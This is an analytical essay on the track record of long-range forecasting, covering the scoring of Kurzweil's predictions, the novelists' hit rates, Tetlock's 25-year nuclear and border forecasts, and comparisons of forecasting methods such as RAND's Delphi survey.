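Stuart Armstrong organized two independent assessments of predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For the first, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine of the 18 volunteers took part, each marking the statements in a separate randomized list as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the same predictions separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

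| Scorer | Predictions for | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Up to 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's first volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The volunteers' results count both "true" and "weakly true" predictions as right. Separating the two removes much of the gap between their results and Luu's. In the 2019 assessment, 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true" and 52% "false", according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020). One reader of the earlier assessment, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, would have given Kurzweil 10–20%, while Armstrong gave him more than 50%.

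Luu argues that even 12% is too high, because it is a share of all the votes and not of the predictions. If each prediction gets the average of its votes, with 1 for true and 5 for false, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". He is right that the two measures differ, but averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If 26 of 34 volunteers call a prediction true and the other 8 call it weakly false, the average is 1.7, which rounds to "weakly true", although three quarters of the volunteers called it true. Averaging affects misses in the same way. Only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) have an average of 4.5 or more, although 52% of the votes were for "false". So the 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% of the predictions were wrong.

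Luu also complains that volunteers could skip statements. This is a serious problem for the first assessment, where most volunteers rated fewer than half of the statements. It matters much less for the second, where 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement. Leaving out the four who had gaps in their lists did not change the percentages.

Three of Kurzweil's predictions show how scorers can look at much the same facts and disagree.

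- **Privacy.** Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major issue because databases would store practically every move they made. Armstrong's volunteers gave this the second-best average of all 105 statements. Wikipedia's entry combined the point about privacy with a claim that cameras would watch public places and workplaces everywhere and record everything permanently. Luu marked the whole entry wrong, since this is true only of some places in some countries.

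- **Intelligent roads.** Kurzweil expected that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That makes 50%, but anyone who treats the sentence as a single prediction gets 0%. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster: if three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, one mistake counts four times.

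- **Computing power.** Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, roughly his estimate for the human brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and managed about 11 trillion. By that measure he was wrong by a factor of about 1,800. Luu did not score the prediction at all, because it doesn't define what kind of calculation counts.

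Assessors also disagree about how to score predictions that come true late. A 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that several of the software predictions had only recently come true, including live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation, and that Kurzweil had done worse on hardware and biology. Japanese assessors, who ignore dates, would presumably give him credit for the late predictions, but most of these would still be misses under Mullins's 30% window.

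Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, because even 30% is well above chance for such specific predictions. But Armstrong gives no figure for chance, and the volunteers' scores do not reflect how hard a prediction was. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), the call for volunteers, told them to ignore how trivial a prediction seemed. Luu thinks this matters a great deal, because Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull ones, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants. Implants were already spreading slowly in 1999 and continued to do so.

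### Fitting an ever-faster curve

In his forecasts, Kurzweil assumed that technology speeds up its own development, so that growth is faster than exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals and makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Kurzweil assumed that the doublings would come closer and closer together, which bends the line upwards.

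Whether the line bends makes an enormous difference over twenty years. If computers double in power in the first year and keep doubling once a year, they end up about a million times as powerful. If the number of doublings per year rises by 5% annually from that starting rate, they double about 33 times and end up about nine billion times as powerful. If it falls by 5% annually, they double about 13 times and end up about seven thousand times as powerful. A forecaster looking at a few early years could hardly tell these paths apart, yet after twenty years computers on the fastest path would be more than a million times as powerful as those on the slowest.

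The clearest failure is Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy had risen by a few days each year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks each year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by almost half a year each year. He expected it to be rising by more than a year every year within a decade, so that people's expected remaining life would no longer shrink as they aged.

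Luu finds that life expectancy around 2001 was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and by 0.1 in groups who already lived long. It was rising by 0.3 worldwide, but much of that came from poorer countries catching up, which can't continue once they reach the level of the leading countries. A chart of life expectancy since 1950 shows a roughly straight line that flattens over time, even with data only up to 2001. Kurzweil usually liked to plot such charts, but here he relied on three rough figures that suggested acceleration.

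Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* reports that it was 78.9 in the United States. At a gain of 0.2 years per year, life expectancy rises by four years in two decades. Even Kurzweil's inflated starting rate of half a year per year would have added only ten, so his prediction also depended on that rate accelerating. By 2016, fifteen years after his original forecast, he had postponed the date for unlimited life expectancy by eighteen years, from 2011 to 2029.

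Kurzweil at least had a real exponential trend for computers. According to Luu, he plotted the progress of silicon chips together with one much older point from before silicon, when progress was slower. A curve through all the points had to bend, and Kurzweil took the bend as evidence of permanent acceleration. Chip makers were also beating their industry's roadmap at the time, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential.

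Engineers knew that this spurt would not last. They also expected smaller transistors to soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and Luu recalls that undergraduates were taught this. A good forecast in 2000 would have given a lot of weight to a slowdown and some to the ideas that might have prevented one. Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve without looking at what was producing it. His mistake was slightly different from Toffler's, because computing kept improving quickly, but not at the ever-increasing rate that Kurzweil's most dramatic predictions needed.

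### Luu's objections to the Arb scores

Luu thinks that Karnofsky rounds up too. His first complaint is that Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the hit rates instead of counting them as misses. Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous predictions, so the exact effect can't be calculated from the totals, but counting the whole group as wrong gives a lower limit for each hit rate. Asimov's overall score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. These are still several times higher than the scores of Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, and Luu accepts that a large gap remains.

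Luu has a stronger case against some of the predictions that Arb marked "unambiguously right". One is a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable, and another is a remark that society "may well" make full use of the computer's power to foster creativity. Luu would not have scored either, because neither could ever be wrong. He also would not have scored the prediction that pollution will become more apparent with time, because it only extends a trend already under way.

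The three novelists got 11 of their 25 difficult, dated predictions about technology right, or 44%, even with every ambiguous case and near miss counted as wrong, so their record doesn't rest only on soft predictions. The sample is small, and Luu might well reject some of the 11 hits, but he would have to reject most of them to bring the rate down to Kurzweil's.

Arb concedes that the predictions are usually very vague and that almost none name a year, a technology and a measurable result. It published its data and offered readers $5 for every cell they got corrected, which Luu accepts as one way to deal with unreliable raters. Not every disputed verdict favored the writers. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D.", or cash on delivery. Arb thought he meant commercial trips and marked him wrong. A reader argued that he was right because he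 meant the technology would be ready as soon as somebody paid for it. Karnofsky says that he did not agree with every score, and that he published the full lists so that people could judge the difficulty for themselves.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to read a prediction. Luu asks whether it came true as written, while Karnofsky asks whether the writer correctly foresaw something about the future. An investor who needs a technology to exist by a certain year should prefer Luu's test, but someone deciding whether a possibility is worth studying could reasonably choose Karnofsky's.

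*Futurism's Track Record* reaches a conclusion between the two, based on wide reading rather than a systematic count. It finds that past futurists were far better than the educated opinion of their day at seeing what would become feasible, but were often too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting social consequences. Arb's figures fit this fairly well. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all did better on purely technological predictions than on those about economic and cultural effects, where their hit rates were 32%, 40% and 19% respectively.

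Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about whether to give credit for difficult predictions, and neither has a good way to measure difficulty. Karnofsky gives Asimov credit for predictions that seemed surprising for their time. Luu gives Kurzweil no credit for boldness, because his bold predictions were the ones that failed. In Luu's example, someone makes 40 boring predictions and 22 wild ones, and gets 7 of the boring ones right and none of the wild ones. That person deserves no extra credit for making wild predictions. The reasoning is sound, but the numbers are hypothetical, and Luu never sorted Kurzweil's actual predictions into boring and wild.

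The hardest disagreement to settle is over whom today's AI forecasters resemble. Karnofsky compares them with novelists who were guessing off the cuff, and expects more effort to bring better results. Luu thinks they are closer to Kurzweil. The report on transformative AI that he criticizes runs to hundreds of pages, but he says its conclusion depends largely on how much computing a dollar will buy after 2025. The report's model puts the probability of transformative AI at 34% if that amount stops improving, and at 88% if computing is unlimited and free. Luu says that the crucial estimate came from someone without deep knowledge of chips, and that calibration training can't make up for that. A supporter of the report could find the same figures reassuring, since even the most pessimistic assumption about hardware leaves a one-in-three chance, but Luu considers 34% too high without a strong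 argument for it.

Kurzweil's reputation depends partly on what happens with AI, since he has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. Karnofsky expects him to look broadly prescient, though rather early, if advanced AI transforms this century, and "quite off base" if it doesn't.

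## The view that the historical record teaches little

Karnofsky and Luu draw different lessons from old predictions, but Luke Muehlhauser, who had examined Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in 2016, came to doubt that they teach much at all. For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he searched for systematic studies of long-range forecasts, found a few, and commissioned another (the one by Mullins). He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them. He was judging the evidence and doesn't argue that long-range forecasting is impossible. Open Philanthropy planned to keep making such forecasts so that it could score them later.

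### The case against the old studies

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another of his examples, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, is easier to score. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so a scorer only has to decide how much error to allow.

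Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins's researchers found two sources to check it against, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities, and the words used instead are often too vague to replace them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Baselines are usually missing too, which makes it risky to compare forecasters who worked on different subjects. A weather forecaster may score better than someone who forecasts new social movements just because the weather is easier to predict.

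The forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results, though Japan's Delphi surveys are at least a partial exception. Few exercises made people or methods compete on the same questions, so if one method scored better, a later researcher can't tell why. People who extrapolated trends, for example, may have chosen easier subjects.

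Finally, Muehlhauser worries that today's forecasters may not resemble the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy's staff often know to start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before), and many have trained in calibration, which should help them. But they write their forecasts quickly, as a minor part of their jobs, and some of the events they forecast have never happened before.

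### Which objections are fatal to a hit rate

If predictions are so vague that two fair readers can reach opposite verdicts on most of a list, the list's hit rate measures the scorer's generosity. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb marked the prediction right. When a reader questioned this in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, the person who collected the data agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader replied that the prediction was a complete miss.

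The lack of a baseline is just as serious for anyone who wants to measure skill, even when the count itself is perfectly correct.

Missing evidence only makes a hit rate less precise, though sometimes by a lot. Mullins's 35% hit rate leaves out 326 usable forecasts that were never scored. The true rate would be 20% if all of those were wrong and 63% if all were right. It is probably much closer to 35% than to either extreme, because the researchers left some forecasts out for lack of time. But forecasts that came true may also have left more evidence behind, which would make 35% too high.

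The other objections limit what anyone can conclude from a hit rate, but they don't make it wrong. Without probabilities, a researcher can't measure calibration. If the forecasters had weak incentives, more motivated people might have done better. The lack of controlled comparisons is a bigger problem for Albright and Luu, because both want to explain why some forecasts succeeded but couldn't separate the forecaster's method from talent or choice of subject.

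### A test that took 25 years

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. For the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts precise questions about politics and economics and collected their answers as probabilities. But few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates by 2005, so the book's "long-term" results mostly cover forecasts made three to five years ahead.

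Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than that suggests. On the book's scale, experts' forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and 13% over the longer period. The typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies rose only from about 15 to 16 percentage points. In Tetlock's next tournament, superforecasters, who had ranked at the top in earlier rounds, were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Ordinary forecasters did little better than chance a year ahead.

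In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored a set of 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. They did so partly because Muehlhauser had pressed them to. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if a verifiable test explosion backed it up. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

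Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give the forecasters what they call a sporting chance, since borders and nuclear status change slowly. They left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. They counted people as experts if the subject was central to their careers. On nuclear weapons, 4 people qualified in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and on borders, 9 did. The other forecasters were well-educated generalists.

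The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. One baseline assumes that nothing will change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. This second baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | "Nothing changes" | Actual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
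| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

At 10 and 25 years, everyone beat both baselines on average. The nuclear experts did so by a wide margin, but the border experts did no better than the generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to three commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries. The nuclear experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three that did test and declare, probabilities of 71% to 75%, while the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The experts also gave lower probabilities to countries that never built a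 bomb, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against the generalists' 14%). Their largest error was on Iran, which they put at 52%.

### How quickly accuracy fell

Every group's Brier score got worse as forecasts looked further ahead, and Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the error grew two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. But the "nothing changes" baseline also got worse. More countries acquire nuclear weapons in 25 years than in five, and because these events are rare, each additional one makes forecasting harder. The Brier scores therefore exaggerate how much skill the forecasters lost.

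A measure called AUC mostly avoids this. AUC is the chance that the forecasts rank a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen one that did not. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depended much less on how far ahead the forecasts looked than on their subject. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

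Long-range forecasters also have to add up risk correctly. If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, then its probability over *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 10% risk per five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more did not raise their estimates for longer periods enough to match this compounding. The nuclear experts came closest, but expertise made no statistically clear difference overall to how closely people matched it.

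These results rest on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues compared the nuclear experts with the generalists using 126 data points, from 42 questions at three horizons each. The event happened in only ten of them, five of which come from Pakistan's 1998 tests. Because the data points are far from independent, the published significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The experts' advantage remains when only the three countries that went nuclear are counted, so it did not come just from dismissing Sweden and Brazil, but three countries is a very small sample.

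The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale with no options between 0 and 10%. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues themselves attributed the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. If a nuclear war had occurred in that decade, the experts would have looked worse than the generalists on this question.

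Still, Tetlock's own data now contain some evidence that people can forecast politics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", whereas in 2015 he wrote that there was none. Open Philanthropy's forecasts offer weaker support. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that longer horizons did not reduce their accuracy, but the foundation was so young that it can have had few, if any, ten-year forecasts to check.

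### Whether bombs and borders can stand in for technology

Building a nuclear weapon is an engineering project with known steps. A country needs fissile material, facilities to produce it and years of work, and specialists can follow much of this. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that someone who only reads the news may miss important technical details and so overestimate how easy a bomb is to build. Border changes, by contrast, have many local causes, and no specialist knows them all. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, another of the commentators, argues more generally that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone sees them. If that is right, forecasters should do well on technologies that develop through known steps, which fits Luu's view that deep knowledge of a field improves forecasts.

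The comparison has serious limits, though, because forecasting which countries will build nuclear weapons is more like forecasting who will adopt an existing technology than forecasting an invention. The United States had exploded a nuclear weapon in 1945, so forecasters in 1988 already knew one was possible. The experts' advantage seems to have come largely from understanding politics. One accurate forecaster in 1997 reasoned that many states *could* build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and worried about South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism was stronger than sanctions.

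The forecasters also worked from a list of candidates, whereas Kahn and Wiener had to think of their hundred innovations themselves, and Kott and Perconti's military writers could miss a weapon entirely. "Nothing changes" is a sensible first guess about a border, but for computing power it would have been wrong within a couple of years. Forecasts of slow political change are therefore some evidence of whether people can rank known possibilities over 25 years, but much weaker evidence of whether they can predict when a new technology will arrive in a fast-moving field.

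### Whether flawed studies can add up

Karnofsky knows Muehlhauser's objections but still sees a pattern of people often getting 40–50% of their interesting predictions right. This is a reasonable argument, because many flawed pieces of evidence can together give a decent estimate if each is wrong in a different way and the errors tend to cancel.

They don't cancel if all ten thermometers read too high. Suppose each study's hit rate contains an error of typical size *s* that all the studies share, and another of typical size *e* that is its own. The typical error in the average of *n* studies is then

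√(*s*² + *e*²/*n*)

If *s* and *e* are both 10 percentage points, one study is typically off by 14 points and the average of four studies by 11. Adding more studies never reduces the typical error below 10 points.

Nearly all the scorers in the retrospective studies knew what had happened before they decided what a vague forecast meant, and hardly any of the studies had a convincing baseline. Albright, Hines and Mullins all scored forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, so their agreement that roughly 37–49% came true, depending on the standard, is mostly evidence about that book.

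The 40–50% pattern is also not very regular. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, which found 76% and 37%, but says that he had read only their abstracts and that the numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu's futurists scored 10% or less. Even a perfectly regular pattern might come from the way people choose predictions. Writers rarely predict the obvious and usually avoid what seems absurd, so their predictions tend to be uncertain, and a hit rate near half could reflect that choice as much as any foresight, however often it recurs. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) again reports 76% or better and recommends long-term forecasting to NATO.

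Comparisons between fields within a single study are more trustworthy than any overall hit rate. A generous scorer raises the hit rates for both computers and vehicles, so much of the generosity cancels out when the two are compared. Information technology did better than most physical technology in Kahn and Wiener's list, in the US military forecasts and, for fully realized topics, in the Japanese surveys, three sources with different authors and judges. But a flaw that favours one field doesn't cancel out, and giving credit for early arrivals and prototypes may be such a flaw. The studies can't show how much of the gap between fields is due to foresight.

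### What a decisive study would need

Muehlhauser's ideal is a series of forecasting experiments that start now and are scored once the outcomes are known. The organizers would write precise questions, name the data source that will settle each one, and collect probabilities. Where a question can't be made precise, they could name a judge instead. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question about whether two groups would produce convincing evidence of "low-energy nuclear reactions" before 2019. It named two people to decide, and three physicists to settle the question if those two disagreed. Using judges means forecasters have to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics, but it ensures that the question gets an answer.

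The organizers would also have to record baselines on the same day, including the answers of educated generalists and a plain extrapolation of each trend. One reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested checking what sceptics said at the time, which would be easy to collect in advance but is hard to reconstruct later. To learn which methods work, the organizers would assign forecasters to methods at random and reward accuracy. If two methods have true hit rates of 50% and 60% and each gets its own set of questions, the organizers would need about 390 independent questions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

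Tetlock and colleagues also suggest changes based on their own mistakes. Instead of using a scale with steps of 10%, they would ask whether an event will ever happen and, if so, by what date it becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely. They would also have sceptics and optimists take turns choosing questions, so that neither side could pick only hard or only easy ones, and commit to predictions about the result. In their illustration, sceptics expect expertise to have an effect of 0 standard deviations beyond five years, give or take 0.1, while optimists expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.4, which would be an extreme surprise to the sceptics but only a mild one to the optimists.

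Poast also wants forecasters to state the conditions on which their predictions depend. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, but only if NATO dissolved, which it didn't. Technology forecasts often depend on whether someone pays for the work. Researchers could ask forecasters for one probability with the funding and another without it.

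A study of technology forecasts would need questions about both fast-moving and slow-moving fields, and it would have to count a technology's arriving earlier than predicted as an error in timing. Tetlock and colleagues have discussed a new tournament on nuclear proliferation and borders that would run from 2024 to 2049. Even a ten-year study of technology starting in 2027 would have no final scores until 2037.

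## Whether the forecasting method makes a difference

Nobody seems to have run a randomized comparison of forecasting methods over horizons of ten years or more. The closest substitute is a set of three studies done between 2011 and 2018 by a few analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. The analysts sorted old forecasts by method and compared the hit rates. In all three studies, forecasts based on measured trends were right more often than those based on expert opinion, but the reasons may have little to do with method.

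### Two studies for the Pentagon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a 2011 study for the US Department of Defense that checked about 300 technology forecasts. The study recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, horizon, subject and country of origin. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The study used the same 30% window that Mullins, one of the paper's four authors, later used for Open Philanthropy. Kott and Perconti give the hit rates as 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts with horizons over 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers horizons of 11 to 20 years.

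They also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Someone deciding whether to fund a field mostly needs to know whether it will work, while someone scheduling a factory needs the date. Forecasts based on numbers were the most accurate, but expert forecasts included the most events that happened, on time or not. However, a method that produces more forecasts will also produce more that come true, so the conclusion about experts depends on the share of their forecasts that came true, not the number.

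Mullins enlarged the sample in a 2012 report for the same department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts, judged 2,092 specific enough to check, and were able to verify 1,055. Forecasts based on numeric trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts again did better than longer ones. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess. The larger sample makes these results more precise, but it expands the 2011 sample, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

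### The 2018 ranking

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the same was true of long-range forecasts outside technology. For the 2018 study, Mullins could check 435 forecasts from 16 documents, and their hit rates varied widely by forecasting method.

| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Hit rate | Came true at any date | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 80 | 48% | 68% | 5.4 years |
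| Qualitative trends | 1 | 37 | 41% | 70% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 5 | 109 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 4 | 133 | 30% | 52% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 1 | 61 | 16% | 36% | 10 years |

The models include the one behind *Limits to Growth*, and the scenarios include Kahn and Wiener's. The last column covers only events that happened and leaves out twelve outliers with errors of more than 23 years.

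Mullins tested whether chance could explain the differences between methods. Forecasts based on quantitative trends did clearly better than those from scenarios (p = 0.009) or experts (p = 0.0001). Their advantage over forecasts from models (p = 0.10) and qualitative trends (p = 0.31) could easily be due to chance. Even the clear results depend on treating each forecast as independent, although dozens came from the same few authors.

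The top score, for quantitative trends, depends heavily on one of the group's three documents, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of 28 forecasts right. The other two were a United Nations projection of urban and rural population, which got 17 of 40 right, and a UN forecast for agriculture, which got 2 of 10. Without the NASA report, quantitative trends would have scored 38%, the same as models. Groups with so few documents can be misleading. A 1983 report on farming used several methods at once and got all seven of its forecasts right, but Mullins sensibly draws no conclusion from it about combining methods.

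Comparing two NASA reports comes closer to isolating the effect of the method, because the agency and the broad subject were the same. *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*, the only document in the qualitative group, got 15 of 37 forecasts right (41%), while *Outlook for Space* got 68% right. If the forecasts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. This is some evidence in favour of using numbers. But the researchers needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation to check 79% of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space*, against 44% in the other report, so the higher score also depends more on their judgement.

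The forecasting method also varied with the subject. Technology forecasts had a hit rate of 37%, close to demographics (41%) and natural resources (40%), while economic forecasts had a hit rate of only 18%. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and only a tenth from quantitative trends. Scenarios may therefore have scored badly because economies are hard to predict, or economic forecasts because so many came from scenarios. Mullins acknowledges the problem and says a larger sample of economic forecasts would be needed to settle it.

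### Whether experts know what will happen

The 2018 sample does not support the view that experts are best at judging whether something will happen. Even when the date is ignored, expert forecasts came true least often. Only 22 of the 61 had come true at any date, compared with 54 of the 80 forecasts based on quantitative trends.

The other half of the 2013 conclusion has better support. Among forecasts that came true, 70% of those based on quantitative trends fell inside the window, compared with 45% of those from experts.

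Differences in subject matter could explain much of the reversal. Quantitative methods suit steadily growing quantities, whereas people usually turn to experts when there is nothing to measure. A forecast that a city will reach ten million people eventually comes true if the city keeps growing, even if the forecaster is badly wrong about how fast, but a forecast that doctors will immunize people against bacteria and viruses in general may never come true. The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence that experts are bad at judging what is possible, but it removes much of the support for thinking that they are especially good at it.

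### The survey behind the expert score

At least 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one source, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). The report describes an early Delphi survey they ran at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on American defense policy. They wanted expert opinion without a committee, because a persuasive speaker can sway a meeting and people dislike changing their minds in public.

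Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and each round drew an average of 14 or 15 replies. The automation panel's topics ranged from a direct link between shops and banks to a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test.

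Members of the science panel first listed inventions they thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each member spread the probability of each item's arrival across several periods, and Gordon and Helmer used this to calculate the year by which that member gave it an even chance. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and the answers were close enough that Gordon and Helmer announced a consensus and invited objections. For items still in dispute, they summarized the answers for the panel and asked members with unusually early or late dates to give their reasons. In the final round, they shared the minority's reasons and asked for estimates again.

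The table shows how two of the disputed items developed. It gives the median year, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

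On hereditary defects, the panel's answers changed as the method intends, with a fairly stable median and a shrinking range. On personality drugs, the median moved 67 years in about four months, which the final figure alone would not show. The panel's membership had changed, and Gordon and Helmer had reworded some items between rounds. They thought clearer wording had probably helped to narrow the ranges, and were even less sure what had moved the medians. They made no claims for the reliability of the predictions, and wrote that more effort and wiser experimenters would have produced better ones.

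### Why 16% is hard to interpret

Mullins's scoring rule is a poor fit for median dates. For example, the panel's median forecast was that doctors would be able to correct some hereditary defects by 2000. The forecast looked 36 years ahead, so the 30% window runs from about 1989 to 2011, almost exactly the range that held the middle half of the panel's answers. If the true date was as uncertain as the panel's disagreement suggests, this forecast had only about a 50% chance of success, however well the panel understood its own uncertainty. A fair standard for such a survey is therefore a success rate well below 100%.

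The dates may have caused a second problem. Gordon and Helmer ended by describing the world of 1984 and the world of 2000, and several of the forecasts in Mullins's study have those dates. If the panel expected an invention in 1970, it would be part of the world of 1984. But if the researchers treated it as a forecast *for* 1984, its arrival in 1970 would count as a miss. This would help explain why the expert forecasts that came true did so 6.3 years early on average, while none of the other four methods was off by more than about a year and a half.

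Early arrivals explain only some of the survey's misses, because 39 of the 61 expert forecasts had not come true at all. About a quarter of the forecasts looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. Without them, the survey's hit rate would be about 22%, still the lowest of the five methods.

The RAND panels probably did badly, though not as badly as the 16% figure suggests. This result comes from 82 people surveyed in 1963 and 1964, half of them connected to one institute, who were asked about subjects as speculative as telepathy and communication with extraterrestrials. To learn whether asking experts works worse than extending trends, Mullins would have needed expert surveys from other periods and institutions, and preferably trend forecasts of the same events.

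*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper that looks back on the RAND study and its imitators, defends such exercises even when they are inaccurate. It argues that a forecast should be judged by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, which a hit rate doesn't measure. But the personality-drug case suggests that this benefit is hard to demonstrate, because a narrower range may reflect either real learning or just a reworded question.

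### Other Delphi surveys

A much smaller Delphi survey had a far better reported record. In 1981 its panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that when Parente and Anderson-Parente checked the predictions in 2011, they found that 13 of the 18 (72%) were right.

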